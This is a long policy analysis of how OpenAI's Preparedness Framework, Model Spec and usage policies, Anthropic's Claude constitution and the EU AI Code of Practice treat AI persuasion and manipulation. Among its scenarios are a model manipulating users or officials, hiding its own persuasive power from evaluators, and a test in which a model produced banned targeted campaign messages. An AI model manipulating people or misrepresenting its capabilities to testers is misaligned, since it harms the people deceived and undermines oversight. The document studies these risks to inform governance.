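A framework that can stop a release needs reliable tests, because a poor test may lead the company to hold back a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one that scored as safe. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model is in use. He also called the risk more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks, and thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service.

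Training a model not to be persuasive would also make it worse at explaining a medical treatment or helping a student write an essay, whereas training it to refuse questions about growing a pathogen removes little that ordinary users want. The harm from persuasion comes largely from the user's purpose and how the messages spread, and the developer can observe some of that only after release.

Persuasion also leaves more time to respond. A covert campaign has to reach many people, so investigators have a chance to notice it and close the accounts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, for weapons and hacking, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. If that is true of hacking, it should be at least as true of propaganda. The argument is weaker for models whose weights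 anyone can download, since no company can withdraw those.

Even a strict threshold at OpenAI would do little if a propagandist could switch to a rival's model. Rules for election advertising and labels that show where a video came from apply whichever model someone used. This supports OpenAI's call for societal solutions, though its own examples are limited. A label can warn people that a video is artificial, but it does much less for a voter who knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing anyway.

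Finally, OpenAI set strict criteria for tracking a risk so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Every tracked category takes time from testers and the Safety Advisory Group. Persuasion had never blocked a release, and the company was preparing for models that might help a novice make a biological weapon.

The commentary's verdict on the removal is "this seems right to me". This carries some weight because the same text calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety and criticises much of the revision. However, it expresses little concern about changes in people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, and somewhat more about manipulation and deception. On that reasoning, OpenAI could have narrowed the category to manipulation instead of dropping it.

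### The critics and the best replies

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* contains the most detailed objection. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, and that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair afterwards, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that harms from persuasion will always be repairable, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result. A model at the old Critical level could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. It could presumably also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not at that level. Society could not be expected to cope with this even with advance warning.

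This argument exposes a weakness in the fifth criterion, which depends on somebody recognising the harm and wanting to repair it. OpenAI's best reply is that no known model comes near such powers. OpenAI also reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, so it could restore persuasion if the evidence changed. But before releasing a model, OpenAI no longer has to run the tests that would supply this evidence. The reply would be much stronger if persuasion were a Research Category.

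Mowshowitz also asked o3, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to judge the company's reasoning. Its response described the argument as coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended giving persuasion at least Research status. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer can vary with the wording of the question.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI can answer that the framework was never meant to cover every harm and that other safeguards protect individuals. For example, it has since reported that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This is a fair answer about children, but it is weaker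 for authoritarian states, where the government may be the one using the model and has no reason to investigate itself.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Greater persuasive power alone does not show that harm will reach OpenAI's threshold. Etzioni also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The old ratings had never blocked a launch, but they could have done so later, so OpenAI may still have had a commercial reason to remove them. Its motive is unclear from the public record.

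Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The persuasion results offer some support for this concern, since o1 had scored not far below the level that OpenAI would have called clearly superhuman. But the revision also gave AI self-improvement its own category, and even Mowshowitz thought the thresholds for biological and chemical risks had become stronger, so it was not a general retreat.

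Shyam Krishna, who leads AI governance research at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or fold it into its existing rules, and that it remained to be seen how that would work in politics.

### The framework since April 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, although it has promised changes. In August, Constantin reported OpenAI's view that the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking ability of its Astra model as the reasons. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security during training. The post mentions deception as something a misaligned model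 might do, but does not mention persuasion of the public.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also leaves persuasion, one of the framework's original categories, out of its account of the framework's past. The post says that OpenAI published the framework in 2023, well before models approached their present abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

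The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for the same three subjects, cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. OpenAI named no leader for persuasion and did not say that another team was responsible for it, though one may well be.

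In late September OpenAI was still drafting a framework, described in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that would require structured safety documents before major training runs continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses capabilities in the three Tracked Categories of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. A model can therefore reach the top tiers in every category OpenAI tracks without being rated for persuasion.

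OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does include harmful manipulation. But when announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework still does not include persuasion.

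## Rules for the model and rules for its users

OpenAI and Anthropic have no persuasion threshold in their voluntary frameworks, so they depend heavily on rules for their models and users. These rules cover whom a model influences, how, and on whose instructions, and one set of rules may permit a request that another prohibits.

### OpenAI's red line on manipulation

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a guide to good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. OpenAI organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is the value most closely related to manipulation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means that the model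 should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI's broadest statement on manipulation is one of the "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025). In the version of 27 October 2025, the company promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the red lines unchanged.

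This promise applies to every deployment, including products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. It covers campaigns against one person ("targeted") or millions ("scaled"), but it does not define manipulation. The principle is in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, so it has no authority level and is not an instruction to the model.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such principles as public commitments that go beyond behaviour anyone can measure directly. OpenAI also explains there that it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be settling moral questions for everybody. A model told to manipulate someone therefore normally needs a more specific rule to justify refusing.

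In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (standing instructions that users typically do not see) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. It encourages operators to follow this and the other extra principles it has adopted for ChatGPT, but does not require them to.

### The rules that bind the model

The 2025 Spec divides its hard rules and defaults into five levels of authority. Nobody can override a Root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a System rule. Operators can change Developer rules, which come next, and operators or users can explicitly change User rules. Guidelines are the weakest level, because context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly relaxed the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz found this order essentially unchanged in 2026.

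**Political manipulation.** The Spec's most specific rule on persuasion prohibits the model from helping to manipulate the political views of specific individuals. The model may still write political arguments for a broad audience. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule at "platform" level in the February 2025 version. That was then the highest level, so neither operators nor users could switch it off.

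The distinction between individuals and broad audiences is sensible because opponents can read an op-ed and answer it, but they never see a private message that plays on one woman's fear of losing her pension. The distinction does not depend on the size of the effect, though, since a popular op-ed may change far more votes than a private message.

The model should approach questions objectively by default. In February 2025 this was a User rule, and Newsroom America reports that it remains one of the stronger defaults. A debating coach can get a one-sided speech by asking for one, but the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

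An operator can also ask the model for slanted answers, and the 2025 Spec acknowledges that users may not know about an operator's instructions and may have different goals. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. That is reasonable for restrictions users notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss half of their questions. Competition offers less protection against a slant that works because users don't notice it.

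**No other objectives.** The model should not pursue aims beyond those its instructions give it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company designs ChatGPT not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. These rules restrict a model's own agenda much more than an operator's, because a shop that tells the model to sell mattresses has given it that aim legitimately.

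The 2026 Spec also addresses steering people for their own good. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a model that thinks a user should stop gambling may show him how much he has lost this year, but it should not invent a story about a ruined gambler to frighten him.

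The new guidance on agency is a default. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can still change most of the Spec's rules, but that OpenAI keeps firm limits where people need protection.

| Rule in the Model Spec | What it covers | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Red line on manipulation** | Anyone's use of the models for targeted or scaled manipulation | It has no authority level; OpenAI made the promise and has to keep it |
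| **Political manipulation** | Help with manipulating the political views of specific individuals | Neither operators nor users, at its February 2025 level |
| **Objectivity** | Slanted answers | Operators and users, if they ask explicitly |
| **Not lying** | False statements by the model | Operators and users, if they ask explicitly, at its February 2025 level |

Searching the Spec for "manipulation" may also mislead a reviewer. Mowshowitz notes that the new list of risks includes "third-party manipulation". That category appears to cover outsiders who mislead the model, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website, rather than models that mislead people.

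A written rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation.

### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be like a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules about how to act.

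The constitution treats manipulation as a form of dishonesty. An outside summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes honesty as being truthful, calibrated (as confident as the evidence warrants), non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice" (giving vague answers to avoid controversy). To be non-manipulative, Claude must influence people only by legitimate means. The constitution adds the test of whether Claude could disclose the influence to the person concerned.

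The woman who showed her brother the repair bills for a car would pass this test, because the bills would be just as convincing if she told him exactly what she was doing. The dealer who invented a second buyer would fail, because his trick would stop working once the brother knew about it.

A disclosure test has two advantages over OpenAI's rule on political manipulation. It applies to any subject, including shopping, medicine and romance, and it does not depend on how many people change their minds. But it misses influence that still works after it is disclosed. A gambler may keep playing a slot machine even when he knows that it shows near misses for that purpose. The test also relies on the model to assess its own influence. If training has left the model with a habit of praising users' ideas, it may classify the praise as sincere and so not disclose it.

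Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft has a document of this kind. According to Constantin, it published its AI rulebook in September 2026.

### Honesty to the user and harm to others

Suppose a hotel has forty empty rooms, and Claude, working as its booking assistant, tells a guest that only two are left. This breaks the honesty rule because Claude has made a false statement to the person it is talking to. Now suppose the hotel's marketing manager asks Claude to draft an email to past guests with the same false sentence. The honesty rule does not apply because Claude would not be telling the manager anything untrue, so Claude has to judge the request by the harm it might do.

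On persuasion, Claude's constitution mainly distinguishes Claude's own conduct from that of its users. The rule against manipulation is part of honesty and applies to what Claude itself says to its user. Helping a user manipulate a third party falls under harm avoidance, and Claude weighs each case.

OpenAI's Spec has a similar division. Its rules on objectivity, lying and agency mainly protect the person in the conversation. For effects on other people, the model relies on harm minimisation, which Newsroom America describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. The rule on political manipulation is one of those boundaries. The model must use its judgement about much other manipulation of third parties, such as a letter meant to make a sister feel guilty enough to lend money.

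There are good reasons not to extend the honesty rule to everything a model helps to write. A novelist may need dialogue for a confidence trickster, and someone planning a surprise party may need a cover story. A company may want fake phishing emails to train its staff, and a charity for the elderly may want a list of the lies that scammers tell. An absolute ban would block all of these uses, whereas a model that judges requests by their potential harm can allow them and still refuse to help with real scams.

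But judging harm case by case is weak in three ways.

The person who might be harmed is not in the conversation. Suppose a man asks for a letter to persuade his former wife to give up custody of their son, and he describes her as unstable. The model has only his account, so if he lies well, he gets better help than an honest man who admits that he is angry.

The harm in each case may also look trivial, such as a guest losing $15 because of an email. But if the hotel chain sends that email to two million people and one in fifty falls for it, the guests lose $600,000 altogether. The model can take this total into account only if it has information about the number of recipients.

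Finally, the 2025 Spec states that in applications built by outside developers, the model cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A developer could ask it to "draft a reply to this customer" and then immediately show the customer the draft. The model is in effect talking to the customer, but it has reason to treat the text as a draft for somebody else. The developer can therefore move a conversation from the honesty rule to the looser judgement about harm by changing how the software sends its requests.

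### What the companies prohibit their users from doing

Usage policies can cover what happens to a text after the model has written it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. They also prohibit fraud, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). These bans apply whether or not the attempt succeeds.

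A separate OpenAI rule, listed under privacy, also restricts persuasion. It bars users from evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. Someone who wants to tailor messages to thousands of strangers usually has to do some of this first.

OpenAI defines campaigning in its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. The term covers creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The restrictions apply to all users, not only official campaigns.

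- **Allowed:** internal memos, research summaries, budgeting and data analysis, help with speeches or talking points that a person will deliver, and ideas for slogans.
- **Prohibited:** campaign emails, texts and robocalls, public-facing campaign chatbots, fake endorsements or voter letters, deciding which voter should get which message, and individualised messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one.

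The ban on individualised messages is stricter than the Model Spec because it applies to honest messages as well as manipulative ones. OpenAI says it imposed the ban because the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. The company also refuses to run political advertisements on its platform.

The definition of campaigning leaves out political causes that are not on a ballot. An energy company might build a chatbot that argues against a carbon tax. If no vote on the tax is pending and the chatbot mentions no candidate or party, it falls outside the definition. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but the help article does not define the term, and it is unclear whether the ban would cover a chatbot aimed at the public. The chatbot would break the ban on deception if it lied, but probably not if it only left out facts that weakened its case.

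OpenAI can also make exceptions for particular partners after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. The policy's example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The policy does not state which restrictions OpenAI would never waive, so it does not rule out an exception to the ban on manipulation, although the red line in the Model Spec would count against one.

Anthropic's policy allows more political uses than OpenAI's. A revision that took effect in September 2025 replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The policy also prohibits psychological manipulation. Under these terms, a party volunteer could ask Claude to write an honest leaflet for every household in town, which OpenAI would probably treat as scaled campaign messaging.

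### How the companies look for influence operations

A ban on covert campaigns is useful only if someone detects them. In 2023, according to Futurism's *This is what it took?*, OpenAI was still working on a classifier to flag political use of ChatGPT. For the 2024 US election, researchers for Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* used an ordinary paid account to generate personalised campaign advertisements for various types of voter in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI was apparently not enforcing its policy. Their experiment shows that the model complied, but not whether OpenAI would have caught a real campaign that did the same thing thousands of times. It is also too old to show how well enforcement works now.

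OpenAI has intelligence, safety, security and integrity teams that look for patterns of misuse and investigate covert influence operations. When they identify abuse, the company restricts or closes the accounts. It has published reports on its findings since February 2024. Its election statement includes no figures for operations found or people reached.

Automated flagging alone would not be enough to identify influence operations, because they are rare among ordinary users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to covert campaigns. A classifier that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 campaign accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a campaign. Investigators therefore need further evidence, such as several accounts asking for the same slogan in twelve languages, or the resulting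 text appearing under invented names on social media.

A company can search its own records, but much of an influence operation takes place elsewhere:

- **Publication.** A campaign might generate one article and post it from 500 fake accounts. The company's records would show a single request for an article.
- **Other models.** The campaign can spread its work over several companies' services, or run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no developer is watching.
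- **The readers.** A record of what the model wrote does not show how many people saw it or what they did next. A campaign with 10,000 posts may have had almost no readers.

Any count of operations found is therefore a minimum. A rising count might mean more campaigns or better investigators.

OpenAI covers part of this gap for images with an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot and a public tool that checks for it, but neither helps with persuasive text.

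Outsiders could test enforcement, as Mozilla's researchers did. But OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" while allowing model evaluation and benchmarking within its rules. A researcher hoping to repeat Mozilla's experiment might not be sure whether it would count as prohibited testing or permitted evaluation.

### Three requests under each text

A tenant asks for an 800-word op-ed arguing that her city should limit rent increases, which she plans to send to the local paper under her own name.

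The Model Spec permits this because she has explicitly asked for one side, which overrides the objectivity default, and because the article is for a broad audience. Under Claude's constitution, the article does not deceive her, since she asked for it and knows that it is one-sided. Claude would also consider possible harm to readers and find little, unless she wanted invented statistics. Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit the article either.

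Only OpenAI's usage policy leaves any doubt about whether the article is allowed, because if rent control is on the ballot next month, the article advocates for a ballot measure. It is still probably acceptable. OpenAI's practical test is whether someone is setting up a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale, or automates their distribution, and one resident writing one article is doing neither. If she asked for 300 versions to submit under 300 names, OpenAI would treat it as astroturfing (faking public support), and any model given the plan could easily recognize the harm. But if the 300 requests came in separate conversations, a model might not detect a problem with any of them.

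A campaign worker gives the model a file on Mrs Doyle, a retired bus driver who lives alone and worries about her pension. He wants the model to use the file to write a text message that will get her to vote for his candidate.

If he asks the model to frighten Mrs Doyle with a false claim that the other candidate will cut her pension, the request breaks the Spec's rule on political manipulation and both companies' usage policies. Claude would also have a strong reason to refuse on harm-avoidance grounds. The honesty rule would not apply, because the message is for Mrs Doyle and not for Claude's user.

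The texts lead to different results if the message is true, for example if his candidate has promised to protect pensions and he wants to tell her so politely. It is doubtful that this is manipulation, so the Spec's rule may not apply, and Claude may find no serious harm. OpenAI's usage policy still prohibits it as an individualised campaign message, no matter who checks it before it is sent. Anthropic's restriction on targeting voters probably covers it too. A model could therefore follow all its conduct rules and still help a customer break the usage policy.

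The rules are less clear when Mrs Doyle's own daughter wants help writing her a letter about the election. The letter is tailored to one person, but it is not sent at scale, and scale is part of OpenAI's definition of campaigning. The list of prohibited examples does not mention families. A sensible enforcement team would take no action against the daughter, and the model should help her unless she wants to deceive her mother.

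An assistant can steer its own user towards a purchase. For example, a shop might instruct its sales assistant to recommend the shop's own mattresses, and a customer with back pain might then ask it which mattress to buy.

Every text allows a shop's AI assistant to recommend the shop's products honestly, even though the shop profits. A salesperson can describe a good mattress truthfully, and the customer can guess why the shop's assistant favours its goods. The Spec lets operators explicitly give the assistant the aim of promoting their products.

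Suppose a shop tells its assistant, Claude, to say falsely that the price goes up at midnight. Under Claude's constitution, making that claim would be Claude's own dishonesty towards its user. The claim also fails the disclosure test, since the customer would stop hurrying if she knew it was false.

The answer is less certain under OpenAI's Spec. In February 2025 the rule against lying was a User rule, which an operator could explicitly override. Two other parts of the Spec might still prevent the lie. Root rules include limits on breaking the law, and false claims about prices are illegal in many places. The red line on manipulation also applies to operators' products. But neither is as direct as an honesty rule that no operator could override. The shop would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, which prohibits deceiving people, so OpenAI could close the shop's account if it found out.

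Most real sales techniques fall between these two versions. The assistant might mention the customer's back pain in every message, or describe the cheapest mattress last and briefly, and each statement could still be true. The constitution's disclosure test is useful here because it makes Claude consider whether the customer would object to learning why the assistant kept bringing up her back. OpenAI's default on human agency also weighs against these techniques, but because it is a default, the shop's explicit instructions about what to sell may override it.

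| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's usage policy | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Op-ed under the writer's own name** | Permitted | Permitted unless it would do harm | Probably permitted, even on a ballot measure | Permitted |
| **True campaign message to a named voter** | Unclear, because it may not be manipulation | Judged by possible harm | Prohibited | Probably prohibited |
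| **Frightening lie to a named voter** | Prohibited | Judged by possible harm, with a strong case for refusal | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| **Honest sales pitch to the user** | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| **False deadline in a sales pitch** | Uncertain if the operator explicitly orders it | Prohibited as dishonest | Prohibited | Prohibited if it counts as manipulation |

### The rules stay the same as models become more persuasive

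Unlike the safeguards in a safety framework, these conduct rules and usage policies do not get stricter as a model's abilities grow. The Spec's rules depend on who gives the instruction and whom it affects, the constitution's rules depend on the method of influence, and the usage policies depend on the purpose and scale of the use. If next year's model were ten times as persuasive, the tenant could still ask for her op-ed and the shop could still run its sales assistant on the same terms.

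For manipulation itself, a fixed rule is mostly better than one that changes with each set of test results. Lying to a customer is wrong even if she doesn't believe the lie, and a developer does not have to measure a model's persuasive power before telling it not to lie. A fixed rule is also easier for users and operators to understand.

However, models sometimes break their rules. Suppose a sales assistant holds a million conversations and manipulates the customer in one out of every thousand. If it succeeds with 2% of those 1,000 customers, 20 people buy something they did not want. If a later model breaks the rule as often but succeeds with 40%, the number rises to 400, though the developer's compliance figures would be identical. To keep the harm constant, the later model would have to break the rule only once in 20,000 conversations.

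Greater skill also changes the effects of permitted uses. An honest but one-sided argument for a broad audience is acceptable at any level of persuasiveness. But one reason for permitting it is that opponents can reply, and that reason may weaken if only people with the best model can reply effectively. A developer could respond by tightening the rules in stages. For example, once tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of persuasive power, the developer might require it to tell users when an operator had instructed it to promote something.

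OpenAI once tied a usage rule to how persuasive its tools might be. Before the 2024 elections, it said it was still working out how effective they might be for personalised persuasion, and that it would not allow applications for campaigning and lobbying "until we know more". It did not say what finding would lead it to lift or tighten the ban. The ban is still in place, but OpenAI now justifies it on the grounds that society needs time to adapt, a need that no test of a model can measure.

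## How regulation brought the category back

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025 because it judged that the risk did not meet its five criteria. On 10 July, the European Union published a code of practice that requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation in their most advanced models, whatever criteria they use themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both now name the risk in their compliance documents. The Code requires much more than naming the risk, and OpenAI's public document omits several of the other required steps.

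### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks are specific to such models and could cause large-scale damage to, for example, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act states these duties broadly, and independent experts wrote *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) to show companies how to meet them. The Code offers companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways.

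The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to always treat four risks as systemic and assess them: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories can decide for themselves whether other risks are systemic.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The rest of the definition narrows this down:

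- **Targets:** large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.
- **Means:** persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.
- **Particular concerns:** conversations over many turns, and influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect.
- **Possible damage:** harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability.

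This definition could cover a model that deceives one finance minister, because the minister makes high-stakes decisions. It does not cover a model that persuades one lonely pensioner to change a will, although it would cover a campaign aimed at a million pensioners. The Code does not define "distortion". The term presumably excludes changing the minister's mind with accurate figures, but each developer has to decide what counts.

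Although the word "enabling" suggests a person using the model as a tool, the Code lists both the capability to manipulate people and the tendency to do it as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory therefore has reason to examine a model that manipulates people without instructions, a case that Google DeepMind's misuse threshold covers poorly.

### What a signatory has to do about it

The Code sets out a process that a developer must complete before it puts a model on the European market.

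1. **Write risk scenarios.** The developer describes how the harm could come about. One scenario might follow a small group that uses the model to hold private conversations with voters before a close election.
2. **Test the model and estimate the risk.** The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It does not need a figure, since the Code accepts a rating such as "moderate".
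3. **Set risk tiers.** These are graded levels of risk, and the developer must outline the safeguards that each one would require.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, it cannot proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** This is the Commission's body for supervising such models. The report must justify the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

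The report to the AI Office must also contain the model specification, including the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The AI Office can therefore compare a developer's test results for manipulation with the rules the developer sets for the model about manipulating people.

Monitoring continues after release. The developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. To show this for manipulation, it needs benchmark scores no higher than the older model's. A company without a manipulation benchmark would struggle to claim the exemption.

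The rule on tiers matters most for persuasion. Tiers must rest on the model's capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the Code lets a developer use another kind of criterion, but not for the four named risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so it needs tiers even if the developer thinks they are a poor fit.

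METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an example of a measurable tier for cyber offence. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, which anyone with the challenges and the model can check. The template also applies the rule to manipulation, which a developer must always select for assessment and give at least one tier beyond its models' current abilities. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

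### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon had left persuasion out of their February 2025 frameworks, but by signing they committed to address manipulation. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers manipulation.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but the company must still obey the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed.

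The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code have to show by other means that they comply with the law. They must still assess systemic risks, but the articles of the Act that impose this duty do not list harmful manipulation. Meta therefore has more room than OpenAI to argue that its models do not pose that risk.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act also lets it fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

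Signing the Code does not protect a company from any of this. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's compliance document of 28 May 2026 is both the safety framework that California law requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code.

OpenAI adopted the Code's definitions for cyber offence and CBRN weapons almost word for word, but wrote a different one for harmful manipulation. It kept the phrase about strategic distortion but applied it only to behaviour, not beliefs. The definition's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It does not mention high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting, long conversations or influence that people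 cannot detect. The examples are not exhaustive, so OpenAI could still treat the deception of a finance minister as harmful manipulation, but a tester using this definition would probably think first of fake accounts and propaganda.

The difference from cyber offence is greatest in the risk tiers. OpenAI describes three for cyber:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
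- **Tier 2:** the model gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3:** the model, equipped with tools, finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

The section on harmful manipulation is one paragraph long. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the field is so new, and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it does not describe a tier.

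| | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Nearly identical to the EU Code's | OpenAI's own, centred on coordinated campaigns |
| **Probability and severity** | OpenAI estimates both | OpenAI does not yet estimate either |
| **Risk tiers** | Three, with examples | None described |
| **Preferred safeguard or check** | Tests before release, then safeguards to match | Monitoring after release |

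The subject is new, but that does not fully explain the gap. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it describes three of them and gives examples. Google DeepMind also called its manipulation level exploratory, but still defined it.

Developers could easily draft tiers for manipulation that resemble those for cyber. At the first tier, a model might write posts as well as a campaign volunteer. At the second, it might let a dozen people hold convincing private conversations with a million voters. At the third, it might plan and run a whole campaign given only the name of the candidate who should win. It is harder to find tests that show which tier a model has reached.

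OpenAI mainly argues that many of these risks, especially influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring after release. This is a serious argument because the harm depends largely on how messages spread, which a laboratory test cannot show.

But the Code requires monitoring in addition to tests and tiers. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that information about how people use a model can complement evaluations before release. Monitoring also works poorly for the parts of the Code's definition that OpenAI left out. For example, if a model spends three weeks winning the trust of a minister's adviser, the record may look like that of an ordinary user who asks a lot of questions.

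Judged by its public document, OpenAI falls short of the Code on tiers and on estimating the risk, and possibly on testing. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may contain more, because the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from the public summary. Such removals are unlikely to explain everything, since OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach", not that it has withheld its tiers.

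### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework with less publicity. In August 2025 its transparency page listed thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, and mentioned election integrity only as one of several other areas the company studied. When Anthropic announced the framework that December, it named cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation.

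By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic was describing the framework in nearly the same sentence as in December, with "and harmful manipulation" added. The company may have widened the framework to satisfy the EU Code. Alternatively, the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and the December announcement, which was mainly about California's law, did not mention it. The first explanation fits the dates better, but the two announcements are not enough to confirm it.

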